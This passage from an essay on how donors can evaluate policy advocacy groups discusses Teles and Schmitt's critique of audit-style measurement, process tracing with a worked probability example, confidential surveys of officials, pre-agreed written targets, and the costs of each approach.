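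Teles and Schmitt discussed their article again in *A shield not a sword*, an interview by Firetail, a consultancy that shares their approach. Teles said he had meant to give people something to use against donors who demanded the wrong kind of proof. Schmitt described donors who want to know before a project starts that it will work, and when. Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, played every day, in which the advocate supplies the bullet but chance mostly decides when it fires. Taken literally, this would give a campaign less than a 2% chance of success in any year, so it would nearly always fail a yearly review. Preparation still matters, because an advocate who isn't ready will waste the opportunity when it comes.

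Teles would like to see what an organisation measures to improve its own work, but he worries that its measurements will turn into an audit once a donor looks at them. This is a problem for Lewars, whose targets are supposed to serve both the group and the donor. A group that expects to lose its grant over a missed target has less reason to be honest about its chances of success.

Schmitt hoped the article had become less provocative by now, and thought professional evaluators had absorbed some of its ideas. Firetail still often encounters requirements to prove impact to the standard of an audit committee. In *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty*, Shevin and Johnson (2026) likewise criticise technology policy grantmaking built on fixed goals and discrete measurements. They want funders and grantees to build relationships that help them adapt together. Close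 relationships should make it easier for a grantee to admit that a plan isn't working, but can also make it harder for the funder to end its support.

The reply *Assessing Advocacy* relied less on individual judgement and used a written list of conditions. Two evaluators who disagree about a campaign can use such a list to find where they differ. If they have only general impressions, a donor may trust whichever evaluator sounds more confident.

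### Tracing one claim of influence

Process tracing lets an evaluator test a single claim of influence without hundreds of similar cases. The evaluator lists the steps by which a group's work would have led to the result, and the other possible explanations. She then looks for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the rest.

Giving Green's *Future Matters* (2025) contains a claim that an evaluator could test this way. Giving Green, which funds and recommends climate charities, had funded Future Matters' climate work. It spoke with policymakers and nonprofits, who described Future Matters as a trusted partner. It credits the group with helping to get a green steel partnership into the EU's strategic agenda with India and to stop a planned Biotech Act from covering only health, which would have excluded incentives for alternative proteins. These conversations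 are better evidence than a count of reports. But officials can value a group's advice without having changed anything because of it, and Giving Green had an interest in finding that its grant had worked.

To test the steel claim, an evaluator could first check whether officials had already included the partnership in a draft before Future Matters first proposed it. If they had, the claim is almost certainly wrong. If not, the claim could still be true, but steel companies or Indian negotiators might have asked for the same thing. The evaluator could then ask the officials who wrote the passage where they got the idea, without mentioning Future Matters.

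This example uses invented probabilities to show how much each step would add. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% belief that Future Matters made the difference. The proposal must have come before the draft if the claim is true, and had a 60% chance of coming first if it is false. Finding that it did come first raises the belief to 42%. Suppose also that an official would name Future Matters unprompted 40% of the time if the claim is true, and 4% of the time if it is false. Hearing the name raises the belief to 88%. Not hearing it lowers the belief only to 31%, so a discreet group loses little if the official doesn't name it.

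Process tracing works best when a group claims something specific. A claim that a group "shaped the debate" is hard to test this way, because almost any evidence would fit. The evaluator also has to list the right rival explanations, which takes the political knowledge that Teles and Schmitt consider essential.

### Asking the officials

Lewars has found it surprisingly effective to call congressional staff and ask how influential a project was. A donor could do this more systematically by asking officials to rate advocacy groups in confidence. The evaluator, not the group, should choose whom to ask and should include staff who rejected the group's proposals as well as those who liked them. Otherwise the ratings will have the same weakness as the testimonials that British universities collect for the REF.

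A useful questionnaire would cover several groups, so that officials don't know which one is seeking money. Officials would say which groups they had dealt with, whether any had changed a text or a decision, and what would have happened otherwise. The evaluator could also list an invented group. If a quarter of the officials called it helpful, she would know how much of the praise for the real groups was politeness.

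Asking more officials reduces random error but not a bias they all share. If the random error in each rating on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2, averaging 12 ratings reduces that to about 0.6. But if all 12 officials prefer advocates who make modest requests, the average will still favour modest groups. The Center for AI Policy might have scored badly with such officials because of its ambitious model law, even if its lobbying was skilful.

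Evaluators also use the term "policymaker ratings" for a different exercise, in which advocates rate how strongly each politician supports their cause and how much power the politician has. Repeating the exercise after a campaign shows whether the advocates think support has grown. The advocates know the politicians well, but they are partly judging the results of their own campaign.

### Secrecy, bias and cost

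A policy group can put a confidential result in a written target, such as getting one office to accept a particular edit, and the donor can keep the document private. The group may still refuse, since a leaked list of targeted legislators could destroy its relationships. Lewars calls it a huge red flag when a project won't agree to ambitious, clearly defined targets. That seems too harsh for a group that offers a clear target but won't write down the legislator's name. The group could instead give the name to a trusted reader, who would confirm the result to the donor without identifying the office.

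Advocates may tell an evaluator they already trust more than they would put on any form. Teles and Schmitt warn that this trust can take years to develop, and that advocates may hide their problems from consultants they don't know. But when the evaluator can't repeat what she heard, other donors have to accept her verdict without seeing the evidence for it. The Center for AI Policy's supporters also faced this problem.

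Written targets are better than expert judgement at stopping groups from reporting only their successes. A group with eight independent targets, each with a 20% chance of being met, will meet at least one 83% of the time. If it chooses afterwards what to report, it will usually have a success to announce, but with a list agreed in advance, the donor also sees the misses. The list doesn't stop a group from claiming too much credit for a law that passed. Process tracing and officials' ratings are more useful for judging credit, though officials can also exaggerate an advocate's role when they like the advocate.

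Evaluators have biases of their own. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that groups competing for money may judge each other too harshly, and that leaders who are friends may be too generous. Agreeing on targets in advance doesn't remove this bias, because somebody has to decide which targets are ambitious enough. An adviser who dislikes lobbying could require lobbyists to get laws passed while asking researchers only to publish papers.

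Lewars estimates that a group needs about half a day for a plan like this, not counting the donor's time or the fee of a consultant who negotiates the targets. Someone who had done such reporting inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Lewars answered that reporting on the climate plan would take less than ten minutes, because each target was either met or not. He agreed that funders should share indicators, and thought they should negotiate this among themselves because grantees have less power to insist on it.

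Expert judgement takes more time, and the experts already have little to spare. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) says that as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund he spent far more than the required hours in both 2024 and 2025. He still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, and he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Interviews also take up officials' time. Twelve calls about each of the 130 or so organisations that Future Matters coordinates would mean about 1,560 calls, many of them to the same few offices. One shared survey would take much less of officials' time, but its mistakes would affect every donor who used it.

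Donors could save the interviews for their largest grants and for groups whose claims would change a decision. They could also apply Lewars's method to the experts by having the grantmaker write down, before each grant, the chance of each result with and without the money. The donor would later score the forecasts that events can test. Teles and Schmitt hold that how good the evaluator is matters more than what form the evaluation takes. A record of forecasts across many grants would give a donor some evidence of which evaluators to trust, although it would be better evidence of how well they predict politics than of how well they judge a group's contribution.
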